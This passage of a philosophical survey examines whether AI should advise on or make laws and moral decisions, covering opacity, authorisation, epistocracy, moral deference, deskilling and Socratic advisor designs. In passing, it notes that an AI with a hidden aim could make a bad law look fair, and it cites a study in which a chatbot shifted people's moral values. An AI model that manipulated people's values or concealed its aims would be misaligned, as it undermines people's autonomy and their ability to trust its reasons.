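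Refusing to use such systems would be difficult, because the technology that feeds them is everywhere and often unnoticed. It would also mean giving up benefits, such as the extra tax evasion that understaffed authorities could catch with algorithms. Danaher also takes seriously the legal scholar Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, although programmers can build bias into the software. He therefore treats opacity as one drawback to weigh against gains in results and fairness.

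He then considers four ways to keep the systems while keeping people involved, and doubts that any of them would work alone:

| Proposal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Require human review of automated decisions | Reviewers may not understand the system, and if only experts do, the experts become a new elite |
| Enhance people's minds with drugs or implants | Modest enhancement would not make such unhuman processes intelligible |
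| Let citizens record and monitor officials | Recordings do not explain a calculation that no official made |
| Pair each person with an algorithm of their own | Someone else must build it, and its owner may simply defer to it |

Danaher notes that top chess players could make worse partners for a computer because they were too inclined to second-guess it, which suggests how easily a partnership can turn into deference. Even merging people with machines, which he considers speculative, might not make the systems intelligible unless people gave up being separate agents. He thinks the most promising combination is a law that allows only systems the best human minds can review, along with enhancement that brings other people up to that level, but he is not confident the enhancement would arrive in time.

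Danaher was writing about data-mining systems, many of which could not explain their results. An AI advisor can now discuss its draft law with a patient for as long as she likes, though the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the draft. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) argues that openness about an algorithm's inner workings matters less than whether the algorithm can help people understand why its decision is correct. For value questions this seems largely right. The patient wants to know why excluding her is fair, and she can judge the argument without knowing how the machine arrived at it. The inner workings still matter if the AI might have a hidden aim, because an AI that argues skilfully can make a bad law look fair. Even a perfect explanation would meet only half of Danaher's requirement, since the patient could understand the law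 without having helped to make it.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, challenges an earlier step in the argument. He holds that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of rulers' duties and the public's rights. For instance, a minister who hides his reasons for a law may wrong citizens to whom he owes an explanation. But algorithms seem not to have duties of this kind, so the standards people apply to human rulers have less force against them. Volkov thinks critics of rule by algorithm need new grounds for their objection, but he does not conclude that such rule would be legitimate.

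Critics could answer that the people who install an algorithm still have duties. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty. A parliament that handed decisions about assisted dying to an AI whose reasoning it could not follow might therefore wrong patients even if the AI did not. This reply is weaker long after a complete handoff, when no living person chose the system or could remove it. The duty also doesn't entitle everyone to an explanation of every automated decision. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right of that kind is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

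### Authorising a law

A different objection is that nobody has authorised the AI's laws. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that studies data on the whole population and proposes policies that people generally find far better than those of their politicians. The politicians start adopting its proposals, and eventually the citizens vote to let it decide everything. Slater stipulates that its laws are the ones people would favour if they were fully informed, so any remaining fault must lie in how the laws are made.

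Slater compares Landru to an assistant who orders new office furniture without being asked. The employer can feel wronged even if she was about to order the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to make such decisions, she would have no complaint against him, but she still wouldn't have made them herself. Slater thinks this matters because of autonomy. He follows the philosopher Ben Colburn in taking autonomy to involve deciding what is valuable and being responsible for the shape of one's life, and he extends the idea to whole societies.

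People cannot be responsible for a decision they know nothing about. Slater concludes that a society can authorise a law only if it knows enough about the law and the reasons for it, so an AI lawmaker would have to explain itself. Not everyone needs to understand the explanation, as long as some people can and are able to explain it to the rest. The public must also have a regular say, so a single vote to empower Landru would not be enough. One of his models is Ireland, where a citizens' assembly set the question for a referendum on abortion. An AI could similarly draft laws for the public to approve.

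Slater does not settle how much people must know. If every citizen had to understand the case for each law, few existing laws would meet his standard, and it would face the problem Mulligan finds in Estlund's. If only some people need to be able to explain each law to the rest, an AI could write all of a country's laws, provided that it gave clear reasons and voters approved the laws. The country would then have authorised its laws without necessarily having process ownership of them, much like the assembly that adopts an AI's draft on trust.

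### Equality under an AI

Some philosophers object that epistocracy, or rule by the wise, makes everyone else inferior. *Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund, 2019) gives a simplified version of Niko Kolodny's argument that people have a right not to live in a broad social hierarchy. Because undemocratic rule, including epistocracy, is such a hierarchy or produces one, the argument concludes that people have a right against it. Kolodny thinks hierarchy matters especially among people who share a social setting and are affected by one another's attitudes.

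That qualification strengthens Lechterman's reply that an AI ruler would not live among the people it ruled. They would be certain that it was smarter than they were, but that is not like having a neighbour who can look down on them. Unless the AI had an owner, Kolodny's argument seems to fail at the claim that undemocratic rule creates a social hierarchy.

Estlund offers a related idea that depends less on attitudes. A person is subject to others if they can make laws that apply to her. By this definition, everyone in a democracy is subject to other people, since the majority can make laws that an individual opposes. But the subjection is symmetrical, because any two people have the same legal power over each other. Estlund explores the hypothesis that people have a right against asymmetrical subjection. Giving one person two votes would violate this right, and so would exempting a monarch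 from the laws he makes.

Estlund defines symmetry as a relation between persons. If no one controlled an AI lawmaker, no person would have legal power over any other, and everyone would be equally subject to the AI. But the AI would have all the power over the law and need not be subject to it, which looks like an extreme asymmetry. Whether the right rules out this arrangement depends on whether the AI counts as one of the parties.

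Estlund's reading of Rousseau raises a similar difficulty. Rousseau thought people stay free when they obey the general will, which is part of every citizen's own will. On Estlund's reading, voting is merely a reliable way to discover the general will, so an oracle could replace voting without making people less free. Estlund does not endorse this account of freedom, but anyone who does will find it hard to object to an AI that could reliably discover the general will.

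### The competence gap

Even if people have a right against asymmetrical subjection, and it holds against an AI, Estlund thinks it might have limits. He looks for them by comparing epistocracy with paternalism, which he defines broadly as interfering with someone's choices to prevent mistakes that would harm them or be morally wrong. Interference is usually not justified just because someone else would choose better. For example, a good investor has no right to seize a competent neighbour's savings to manage them well.

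Adults may interfere with young children, however, and Estlund explains this with his competence gap proviso. It requires that the person's competence fall below some threshold and that interference do enough to avoid serious error. Estlund stresses that, despite the proviso's name, a difference in ability is not sufficient. The neighbour keeps her savings because she is competent enough, however brilliant the investor is.

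Democracies already seem to apply something like this proviso when they deny children the vote. Estlund defines epistocracy as a system with an unconventionally high competence threshold for voting. Defenders of democracy therefore can't object to all thresholds and have to explain why the usual one is acceptable but a significantly higher one is not.

The comparison helps epistocracy in one respect. The right against paternalism is strong because it protects people's choices about their own lives, whereas a vote is a share of power over others. A citizen who votes to ban assisted dying is deciding for strangers, so her claim to that vote is weaker than her claim to refuse treatment for herself. But a democratic law that bans a drug for people's own good is paternalistic without subjecting anyone asymmetrically, since everyone has an equal say in making it. So exceptions to the right against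 paternalism do not show that the right against asymmetrical subjection has the same exceptions. Estlund leaves the question open and claims only that defenders of democracy must answer the challenge.

Wherever the threshold lies, it is hard to see how the French convention's members fell below it unless most parliaments do too. If they were above it, an AI could not take over the decision on this ground, however much better its answers were. In the invented example where people are right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, raising the AI's accuracy to 99% would make no difference if 70% is good enough.

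An instrumentalist will find this perverse, because the additional mistakes hurt patients. Estlund partly shares this concern, since he finds it implausible that people must keep democracy however disastrous its results. Letting the threshold rise with the stakes would ease the concern, but if it rose far enough, the proviso would become little more than a comparison of results.

The requirement that the takeover avoid serious error raises a different problem. Both sides in the assisted-dying debate would count it as a serious error if someone died because a relative had pressured them or misused a prescription. If an AI's safeguards would prevent many such deaths, a takeover of safeguards could meet that part of the proviso. But the two sides disagree about what would count as a serious error in a rule on eligibility. Archbishop Moth considers any legal assisted dying wrong in principle,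 while a patient in lasting pain who is not dying considers it a serious error to restrict the law to terminal illness. Nobody can say whether the AI would avoid serious error here without first taking a position on the value question. By contrast, adults can usually apply the proviso to small children because they broadly agree about what would harm a child.

The proviso therefore supports letting AI make particular findings more strongly than it supports letting AI make the law. The surgeon Zubir Ahmed said that he is wrong as often as he is right about who has six months to live. If that is true of doctors generally, they may well fall below any sensible threshold on that question. There would then be a good case for letting an AI that predicted much better make the prognosis, but legislators would still decide whether six months was the right limit.

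Estlund thinks democrats can answer the epistocrat by arguing either that equality outweighs the benefit of better decisions or that democracies decide well enough to reduce epistocracy's advantage. An AI advisor strengthens the second argument, because if its advice helped an assembly avoid its worst errors, an AI that took over would have fewer serious errors left to prevent. How many fewer depends on whether the members listen, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts they would when it matters most.

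### Albania's public contracts

In 2025 the Albanian government announced that an AI would choose the winners of all its supply contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. The aim was to end corruption and bias, according to *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, an essay by the law professor Michael Livermore in The Regulatory Review.

Much of the work of choosing between bids is factual, such as judging whether a firm can deliver on time, but how much price should count against quality is a value question. In an invented example, one bid scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, and its rival scores 70 and 85. The first bid, which is cheaper, wins only if price makes up more than about 56% of the total score. An AI can measure both bids perfectly and still be unable to work out from the data how much price should count.

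Livermore argues that procurement can also serve a political purpose. Awarding contracts to emerging communities can help bring them into political life, and an algorithm may not be able to distinguish this from corruption, such as an official steering a contract to a relative. He thinks using algorithms for procurement may still be defensible. His wider concern is that an algorithm carries out whatever orders it has, whereas liberal democracy depends on officials who argue, delay and sometimes refuse. A governing coalition that fixed the algorithm's criteria could shut out challengers, and having clerks click "approve" would not restore the resistance that human institutions provide.

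The competence gap proviso fits Albania better than the French convention, because corrupt officials make serious errors that a machine might avoid. These errors may come from dishonesty rather than ignorance, but they harm the public either way. Replacing the officials also takes less away, since they have no personal right to award contracts comparable to a citizen's right to vote. The public still has a claim to control the criteria, because compulsory taxes fund the contracts. If parliament set the weights openly and losing bidders could challenge their scores, the AI would be making mostly factual judgments. If the AI also set the weights, it would be making collective value decisions under the name of procurement.

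## The case that people must work out their own values

The objections to epistocracy are mostly about power over other people, so they hardly apply to someone who consults an AI in private and follows its advice in her own life. Some philosophers think that even she may be missing something. If they are right, even a society that kept every vote and veto could lose something by taking an AI's answers on trust.

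In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. A user can ask whether the pleasure of a steak justifies an animal's suffering and get the correct answer. Howell assumes that there are objective moral truths and that some sources get them right. He sees nothing wrong with depending on a phone to get around New York but thinks something is wrong with depending on one for morality, and he tries to explain the difference.

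On his definition, a person defers when she holds a belief because someone else holds it. If she asks for advice, sees the reasons for it and holds the view for those reasons, she is not deferring. The same goes for an assembly that has worked through an AI's draft law and accepts the reasons for it.

Howell finds some kinds of deference more troubling than others. A legislator voting on assisted dying might rely on an AI for facts, such as how well doctors predict death, which seems harmless. She might already have decided how much worse a wrongful death is than a wrongful refusal, and ask the AI what that implies about a particular safeguard. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so if she can't tell which of her values the AI has used. Or she might ask the AI how much worse a wrongful death is and adopt its answer. Howell calls this foundational deference and considers it the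 most troubling kind, because she takes on a value that doesn't derive from any she already holds.

### Knowing that and understanding why

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys possible explanations for the unease about trusting others on moral matters. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or people cannot pass it on by telling one another. Perhaps such trust damages a person's character or gets in the way of understanding.

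Another possible explanation for the unease is that it's hard to know whom to trust on moral questions. Howell argues that this can't fully explain it. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, so it would be easy to trust an app about this. Yet a person who needed the app to tell her so would be more worrying than one who consulted it about a hard case. Howell also imagines someone with amnesia who discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong. It would be odd for him to readopt the belief for that reason alone, though he could sensibly trust his past self about his wife's name. The unease would apparently remain even if the app had a perfect record.

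Hills's own explanation, from *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that the user of such an app gains knowledge without moral understanding. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply reasons for the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones.

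These abilities matter a great deal to lawmakers, because cases constantly arise that nobody foresaw when the law was written. Suppose a parliament has limited assisted dying to people with six months to live, and a patient with dementia asks for an exception because she will no longer be able to consent by the time she has six months left. Legislators who adopted the limit on trust can't judge whether the reason for it applies to her, because they don't understand that reason. Howell adds that someone in their position is less fit to judge others, or to take part as a citizen in governing them.

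An instrumentalist will reply that the legislators can ask the AI about each new case. But Hills thinks understanding is part of being a good person, as well as a means to good decisions. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes a description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", whereas someone who relies on testimony only has access to one.

Howell agrees that understanding matters but doubts that it is all the app's user lacks. He describes an ethicist who has written two excellent dissertations, one defending utilitarianism and one attacking it, and cannot choose between them. The ethicist asks the app which view is true, and it tells him utilitarianism. He can now explain his verdicts better than most people, but he has let the app choose his morality. Howell contrasts him with a woman who has no theories and explains herself badly, yet reliably does the right thing and responds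 to other people with the right feelings. She understands less, but Howell finds something very admirable in her that the ethicist may lack. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* makes the related complaint that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has nursed a dying parent may understand something about assisted dying that she could never put into an argument.

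Howell's own explanation is that a belief taken on trust tends to be cut off from the rest of a person's character. Someone who learns from an app that she ought to give away much of her wealth may believe it but feel no inclination to give. She may also fail to notice that the only good reasons for her new belief would undermine other things she believes. If she acts on many such beliefs, her demands on other people will seem random, and they will find it hard to trust her.

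A parliament has no feelings of its own, so part of this account applies to it only loosely, but the point about coherence applies well. If a parliament adopted a hundred laws for reasons its members couldn't give, they couldn't tell whether two of those laws rested on conflicting views about how far people may risk their own lives, and would have to trust the AI for that also.

People can have reasons for a view and still be wrong. Another of Howell's characters reasons carefully from his own moral intuitions but makes a subtle mistake and reaches a false conclusion. On Hills's account he lacks understanding, because nobody can understand why a false claim is true. Howell thinks the character still has something that people who defer lack. A parliament can likewise have process ownership of a bad law, but the patients harmed by it may not much care that the legislators had reasons for it.

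### When other people bear the risk

The philosopher David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. He concludes that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required and can even be admirable. In the invented example where people are right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, a legislator who relied on her own judgment would raise her risk of voting for the wrong law from 10% to 30%. If she did this to become wiser, she would be risking patients' lives to improve her own character.

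Understanding has value too, but *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out that this shows only that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, not that people would do better to disregard a reliable source. Howell concedes much of this. He says people should perhaps almost always defer when learning a moral truth any other way would be a substantial burden, and he attributes the shortcoming to the person rather than to the act of deferring. He and Enoch could therefore give a legislator the same advice about how to vote.

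Relying on other people's moral judgment is also more ordinary than the example of the app suggests. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding, and a journalist who is unsure whether hiding the details of a dangerous trip from her family would amount to lying. The couple and the journalist each ask friends whose judgment they trust, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that. The couple have reason to doubt their own judgment because they have a financial interest in the answer. Some people are also better than others at recognising unfairness or racism because they have had more practice, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

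Sliwa thinks these cases disturb people for reasons other than the reliance on advice. For example, if a man has to phone a friend to find out whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, people are disturbed that he didn't already know.

Sliwa's reasons for taking advice also apply to legislators, who have party loyalties and may never have faced a serious illness. But the couple in her wedding example already care about fairness and only want to know what it requires, whereas a parliament might ask an AI which values to adopt. Sliwa doubts that learning to apply a moral norm can be sharply separated from accepting it in the first place. Even if she is right, an AI that advised every parliament could do more harm than a friend who gives bad advice about one wedding. It could spread the same mistake everywhere and leave fewer people who had reached a different view by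 themselves.

People can also defer to an AI now and come to understand its reasons later. Howell notes that everyone starts by taking their elders' word on moral questions and may fill in the reasons afterwards. A parliament could adopt an AI's safeguards at once, to protect patients, and then spend two years working out whether it agreed with them. Legislators have little reason to go back to a law that is working, so the parliament would probably need a deadline, which the lapsing laws Williams proposed would provide.

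### From a person to a people

A people might also lose something as a group that its members do not lose individually. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI that is more likely to be correct than any person or group. One such objection concerns social hierarchy, which Lechterman thinks an AI ruler might escape.

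Donahue therefore offers a new objection, the Collective Moral Achievement Objection. He argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose two countries both treat prisoners cruelly. In one, campaigners spend thirty years persuading the public, and parliament finally ends the practice. In the other, an AI ruler ends it in a day. The second country's prisoners are much better off, and its citizens can still be brave, honest and kind as individuals. But the citizens did not end the cruelty together, and under the AI they will have no chance to end other cruel practices together.

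This objection does not weaken as AI improves. Estlund's competence gap proviso might let an AI take over from people who made bad enough decisions. But if all of a people's laws came from a better judge, making that judge perfect would not give the people any more achievements of their own.

This objection is to rule by AI, so it allows for AI advice, though it is unclear how much. A society that debated an AI's proposals and came to see why they were right could take credit for adopting them, as a scientist can for work that began with a colleague's suggestion. If it adopted each proposal on trust, it would have good laws but could hardly count them as a moral achievement.

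Lovett and Zuehl describe the loss differently in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*. They imagine that a deity creates an algorithm that takes in a society's current conditions and produces perfectly just laws. If the algorithm replaced the legislature, no citizen would have power over any other. If only agents can coerce, the algorithm wouldn't coerce anyone either. Lovett and Zuehl still think citizens would lose something valuable, which is joint authorship of the political arrangements they live under. They call this democratic autonomy.

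People can be joint authors of something that none of them controls, such as the colour of a house that two people decide to paint blue together. On the account Lovett and Zuehl favour, a group has a joint intention when three conditions hold:

- Each member aims for the group to do the thing.
- Each has a plan to contribute, and the plans fit together. One person will paint the front and back of the house, and the other will paint the sides.
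- The members respond to one another, so that most will do their part only if they think enough others will do theirs.

The members of a group are joint authors of a result if their joint intention brings it about in the normal way. Americans who voted for Franklin Roosevelt to create Social Security together could be joint authors of it, even though no single vote decided the election.

Lovett and Zuehl hold that a law is the citizens' own only if it came about because they wanted it. It isn't enough that they like it, or that they would have voted for it had they known more. Slater's imaginary AI, which makes the laws that fully informed citizens would favour, would therefore still deprive people of authorship. This view makes more specific the idea, reported by Lechterman, that people would feel alienated from a world an AI had made for them.

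Voting the AI into power would restore only a little of people's authorship. Lovett and Zuehl discuss small societies in which elders rule for as long as the community accepts them. The members author the elders' rule, but they author the elders' decisions only if they determine what those decisions are. The same would be true under an AI that people could remove whenever they liked.

The argument also raises a problem for citizens' assemblies that make law themselves. Lovett and Zuehl doubt that a legislature chosen by lot could give most people democratic autonomy, because the joint intentions of everyone outside it would have no influence on the law. The members of the French convention may have understood assisted dying better than almost anyone else in the country. But if they had made the law themselves, on this argument it would not have been the country's own law. The elected parliament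 provided the link to voters.

People can also be joint authors of something without understanding it. Two housemates who choose blue because a designer recommended it are still joint authors of the colour. Similarly, a law that parliament took from an AI on trust could express voters' joint intentions, if they wanted such a law and elected the people who passed it. However, Lovett and Zuehl hold that autonomous choice takes some knowledge and rationality, and that people manipulated into their convictions are poorly placed to be authors of anything. Even so, their argument is mainly against handing decisions over to AI, whereas Hills's and Howell's arguments apply to any advice that people take on trust, whoever has the final vote.

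### Doubts about the collective claim

Estlund doubts that a collective has its own right to govern itself. Philosophers still dispute whether there are genuine collective agents, and even if France were one, that would not explain why France should matter morally apart from the French. France's self-government also would not make any French citizen self-governing, because she would still be ruled by something other than herself.

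Lovett and Zuehl reject collective agents for a similar reason. They hold that the intentions that matter belong to individuals who share them. A clarinettist in a jazz quartet helps create a beautiful performance, and this is good for her whether or not the quartet is a separate being that could also benefit. Donahue's objection is more vulnerable to Estlund's doubt because it concerns the achievements of a people rather than of individuals. He could likewise answer that each citizen shares in her people's achievements as the clarinettist shares in the performance. The loss would then fall on citizens, and his objection would not require a collective with rights of its own.

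But most citizens contribute very little to their country's laws. Lovett (2020) argues that people know too little to foresee the outcomes of their political choices, and are so easily swayed that those choices are open to the wrong kinds of influence. If voters are like this, he concludes, they cannot enjoy this part of democracy's value. Lovett and Zuehl accept that people who take no part in politics miss out on it. People on the losing side of an issue also miss out, at least on that issue. The French who opposed assisted dying, for example, are not authors of the new law, though they can be authors of policies that nearly everyone supports, such as the existence of public healthcare.

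Lovett and Zuehl think authorship can still have value when it is shared among very many people. One vote in 300 million has almost no influence, but in their view a citizen's degree of authorship depends on the influence of the joint intention that citizens share, which can be great when millions share it. This is hard to accept in full, because a voter who would have got the same law by staying at home can reasonably feel that she had little to do with it.

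Many people seem willing to give up what authorship they have. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of European and more than 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. But some may have been protesting that politicians already give them too little say, so the survey doesn't show that they place no value on having a say.

People can have a claim to an opportunity even if they do not use it. Lovett and Zuehl compare citizens to adult children, whose parents may owe them the chance to make their own decisions even when the children's aims are not authentically their own. Donahue's objection also concerns opportunity, so it does not require a country to have a glorious record. A public that has ignored assisted dying for decades can still start a campaign about it next year, and the campaign might change the law. If an AI set the law by its own judgment,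 a campaign could change the law only by persuading the AI.

A much harder objection to answer concerns those who suffer while a society works out its values. In the first invented country, prisoners endured thirty more years of cruelty. It would be grotesque to tell them that those years gave their fellow citizens a chance to achieve something. A bystander who can stop an assault should not hold back so that the attacker can improve his character. Some victims cannot share in the achievement. Farm animals do not help make the laws on farming, and foreigners have no vote on the wars that other countries start against them.

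Lovett and Zuehl say that a society as unjust as ours has weighty reasons to adopt the deity's algorithm. They insist only that adopting it would involve a loss, not that authorship outweighs justice. They are also open to the view that authorship is valuable only when people decide well enough, in which case citizens would gain little from having made a cruel law themselves. Defenders of collective achievement could add that victims often help to end the wrongs done to them and may be proud of having won their rights. Some surely are, but most would presumably have wanted the cruelty to stop sooner.

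A society's interest in reaching its own answers can therefore justify some delay, or a somewhat worse law, when the people harmed by it also share in deciding. That interest is too weak to justify allowing a grave wrong that an AI could reliably identify and prevent. Even this limit is hard to apply to assisted dying, because the two sides disagree about who the victims are.

### Moral deskilling

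People may also need to use their moral judgment to keep it. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) discuss the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about moral deskilling, the decay of moral skills that people no longer exercise. Noticing what matters in a situation and working out how to respond take practice. An artificial moral advisor, an AI designed to make people morally better, could remove the need for that practice. Its users might act well while they had it but, if they lost it, be worse at making moral decisions than before they used it. Vallor thinks it would diminish people to be "utterly helpless to act justly and compassionately" without such machines.

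Instrumentalists should take this worry seriously too, because people who had lost the habit of moral argument could not make good use of a right to take value questions back from AI.

Landes and colleagues argue that moral skills are valuable in themselves, whereas reading a map is valuable only as a way of getting somewhere. New technology often makes old skills unnecessary and lets people develop others, but becoming better cooks or drivers would not make up for losing the ability to reason about right and wrong.

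As evidence that relying on a machine can erode a skill, defenders of this view cite research by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), which found that people who constantly use GPS lose some of their ability to find their way. Moral judgment may be more robust than navigation, because someone who asked an AI about every law would still get some moral practice from dealing with her children, colleagues and neighbours. On this evidence, moral deskilling is plausible but has not been measured.

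To measure it, researchers would have to follow people who used an advisor for a long time, take the advisor away, and compare their judgment on unfamiliar cases with that of people who had never had one. Showing that people act on an AI's moral advice while they have it would not be enough. The researchers would also need a way to score moral judgment that people with different values could accept. They could, for example, test the abilities Hills describes, such as explaining a conclusion and extending it to a new case, without grading the conclusion itself.

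Landes and colleagues think the right design could avoid deskilling. They distinguish an authority, whom people believe, from a source of inspiration, which leads people to see something for themselves. Someone who tells a friend that it is raining acts as an authority, while someone who points to the window lets the friend see the rain. An advisor that works as a source of inspiration does not need its users' trust, because they check what it shows them. Landes and colleagues therefore favour advisors that ask Socratic questions over ones that issue verdicts. Contact with a superior machine can also build a skill as well as erode it, and they mention research in which professional Go players improved after observing how AI programs play.

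The drawback is that people can learn this way only what they have the patience and ability to understand. If an AI's best moral insights were too difficult for its users, the users would have to take them on trust or do without them.

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman raise a related worry. Like Aristotle, they think that exercising practical wisdom is part of living well, so an AI that took over people's decisions would deprive them of part of a good life, even if it decided more fairly than they did. Yang (2026) answers them in *Against Moral Deference*. He expects people to keep deliberating, because an AI cannot bear responsibility for a decision. On his Aristotelian view, a responsible agent must grasp the moral significance of what it does, which takes properly formed emotions as well as correct judgment.

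This may be a good reason for people to keep deliberating, but it does not show that they will. A minister can be fully responsible for a decision and still let an AI make it for her. If the AI is usually right, following its recommendation may be her safest way to avoid blame.

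## The case for AI that helps people reason but leaves the conclusion to them

Defenders of a middle position think AI may supply facts, arguments, objections and draft compromises, but that the people responsible for a decision should work out the answer themselves. A minister can let an AI decide for her only if it gives her a verdict to follow, so these defenders would have the AI leave the verdict out.

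Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, reach this position by rejecting what they call exhaustive enhancement, in which people simply do what a machine tells them. They note that people disagree about which ethical theory the machine should follow. They also fear that following a machine would stop moral progress, because a society that had let one decide its morality in the nineteenth century might still hold that century's views on slavery. Bentham's Bulldog tries to address the second worry by requiring AIs that revise their values.

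Lara and Deckers also argue that no computer can be a moral agent, because moral judgment takes an emotional sensitivity that computers lack. This claim is much more controversial, and the middle position doesn't depend on it, since someone could believe that an AI judges better than any person and still want it only to help people reason.

### An AI that asks questions

Lara and Deckers model their assistant on Socrates, who questioned people's definitions and left them to find better ones. The user always gives the first answer and has the last word. In between, the assistant looks for weaknesses in the user's answer, without a list of values to apply.

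Suppose a member of the French convention thinks that people should control their own deaths, and that assisted dying should be open only to those with six months to live. Lara and Deckers give the assistant six jobs, which might go as follows:

| Job | What the assistant might raise with her |
|---|---|
| Check the facts | Doctors often misjudge who has six months to live |
| Clarify concepts | Does "control" cover a choice that someone makes for fear of being a burden? |
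| Test the logic | If control is the reason, why exclude a person facing twenty years of pain? |
| Test ethical plausibility | How the main ethical theories, the law and common opinion treat such cases |
| Warn of personal limits | She has slept badly and hasn't eaten since morning |
| Help to carry out the decision | How to word the amendment she has settled on |

The question about logic is the one most likely to change her proposal, since control alone can't justify a six-month limit. She might drop the limit, or she might realise that she also wants to protect people who could change their minds over twenty years. Either way, she would have a reason to give the patient her rule excludes.

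Lara and Deckers describe an early teaching program that handled a related case in much the same way. Dax Cowart, who had been severely burned in an accident, insisted on his right to stop the treatment doctors had imposed on him. The program showed users interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. It periodically asked them whether he should be allowed to die, then offered information that might make them reconsider.

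Choosing the questions gives the assistant some influence, however neutral it tries to be. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asks what would guide an assistant's choice of questions and objections if it had no values. *AI Moral Enhancement* adds that testing a judgment for plausibility already brings in some moral content. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, suspect that an emphasis on logical rigour leaves too little room for emotion in moral reasoning. In an assembly, a member who had nursed a dying parent but couldn't turn the experience into an argument might do worse under such questioning than a fluent member with a shallow view. An assistant could also steer people deliberately, as a chatbot did with 53 participants in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026).

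### Arguing with the other side

Testing a person's reasons against her own values may not help her understand people who start from different values. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called CONSIDER that argues with its user instead. It is meant for issues such as abortion and war, where people's positions are often part of their identity and there may be no principled middle ground.

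The design follows John Stuart Mill's defence of disagreement in *On Liberty*. An opposing view may be true, or it may contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely false, arguing with it helps people understand their own view better. None of these benefits requires the two sides to agree.

CONSIDER has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. An AI asks what she believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which she confirms or corrects.
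3. A second AI writes a profile of an opponent, with core values, commitments that the opponent would not give up, and a main reason for rejecting her view.
4. A third AI argues with her from that profile and tries to find out whether they disagree about facts or about values.
5. Further AIs analyse the conversation. They show her where the two sides agreed and differed, which moral considerations mattered most, and how far she acknowledged uncertainty.

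The profile comes before the argument so that the opponent doesn't gradually adopt the user's framing or give in to please her. The fourth stage could be especially useful for assisted dying. A member who opposes the law because relatives might pressure old people could be asked whether she would support it if safeguards prevented nearly all such cases. If she still said no, she would have learned that pressure from relatives was not her main objection.

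Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values. They list risks from a February 2026 seminar where sixteen experts tried the prototype. Users might come to prefer arguing with an AI to arguing with one another, or adopt the AI's summary of their beliefs in place of their own words. They might treat the conversation as a contest, or become more entrenched in their views. The "opponent" might also represent only the narrow range of moral views that the model handles well.

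A trial of a tool like this would need a better measure of success than movement towards the centre, which some earlier studies of chatbots used. As Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out, someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale may have reconsidered, but she may also be tired or have deferred to a confident-sounding chatbot. It would be more informative to ask users to state the other side's case before and after using the tool, and have people on that side judge their statements.

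### An advisor built on the user's own values

Another kind of advisor does recommend an answer, but bases it on the user's values. In one design that Lara and Deckers discuss, the user ranks values from a list and the AI works out what they imply. In another, a Catholic could choose an advisor that Catholic experts had designed. Each member of the convention might have an advisor that would take her ranking, go through the testimony, and recommend how to vote on each clause. A member who put protecting vulnerable people above personal control would probably hear that she should support strict limits.

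Lara and Deckers object that a person whose AI advisor applies her values for her would not need to understand how they led to the recommendation, so she might reason no better afterwards. The advisor would also give her no reason to question those values. In Howell's terms, this is the somewhat troubling kind of deference, in which a person supplies the value and lets someone else apply it.

People's values also change, so a ranking may be out of date within months. Giubilini and colleagues, two of whom helped propose the earlier designs, suggest an advisor that adapts to these changes. Their hypothetical system, iSAGE, would learn from material the user selected, such as her reflections on ethical questions, social media posts and transcripts of conversations about dilemmas. It might notice a pattern in her choices that she had missed, as a close friend sometimes does.

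Lang argues that any such advisor faces what he calls the Anchoring Problem, because it has to choose which version of the person to serve. He imagines an advisor with two models of its user, one of the person she is now and one of the person she wants to be. Its advice aims to narrow the gap between them. Suppose a member arrives at the convention as a religious opponent of assisted dying who wants to live more faithfully. In the third month she hears a dying man speak, and she tells her advisor that she now supports the law. There are three possible explanations:

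- The advisor misunderstood her from the start. Lang thinks it can often recognise this case, because she will say that she *never* held the view it attributes to her.
- Her values have really changed. She will then tend to say that she *no longer* holds the view.
- She still holds it but is finding it hard to live by, perhaps because most of her new friends at the convention disagree. She may then say either of these things and be wrong.

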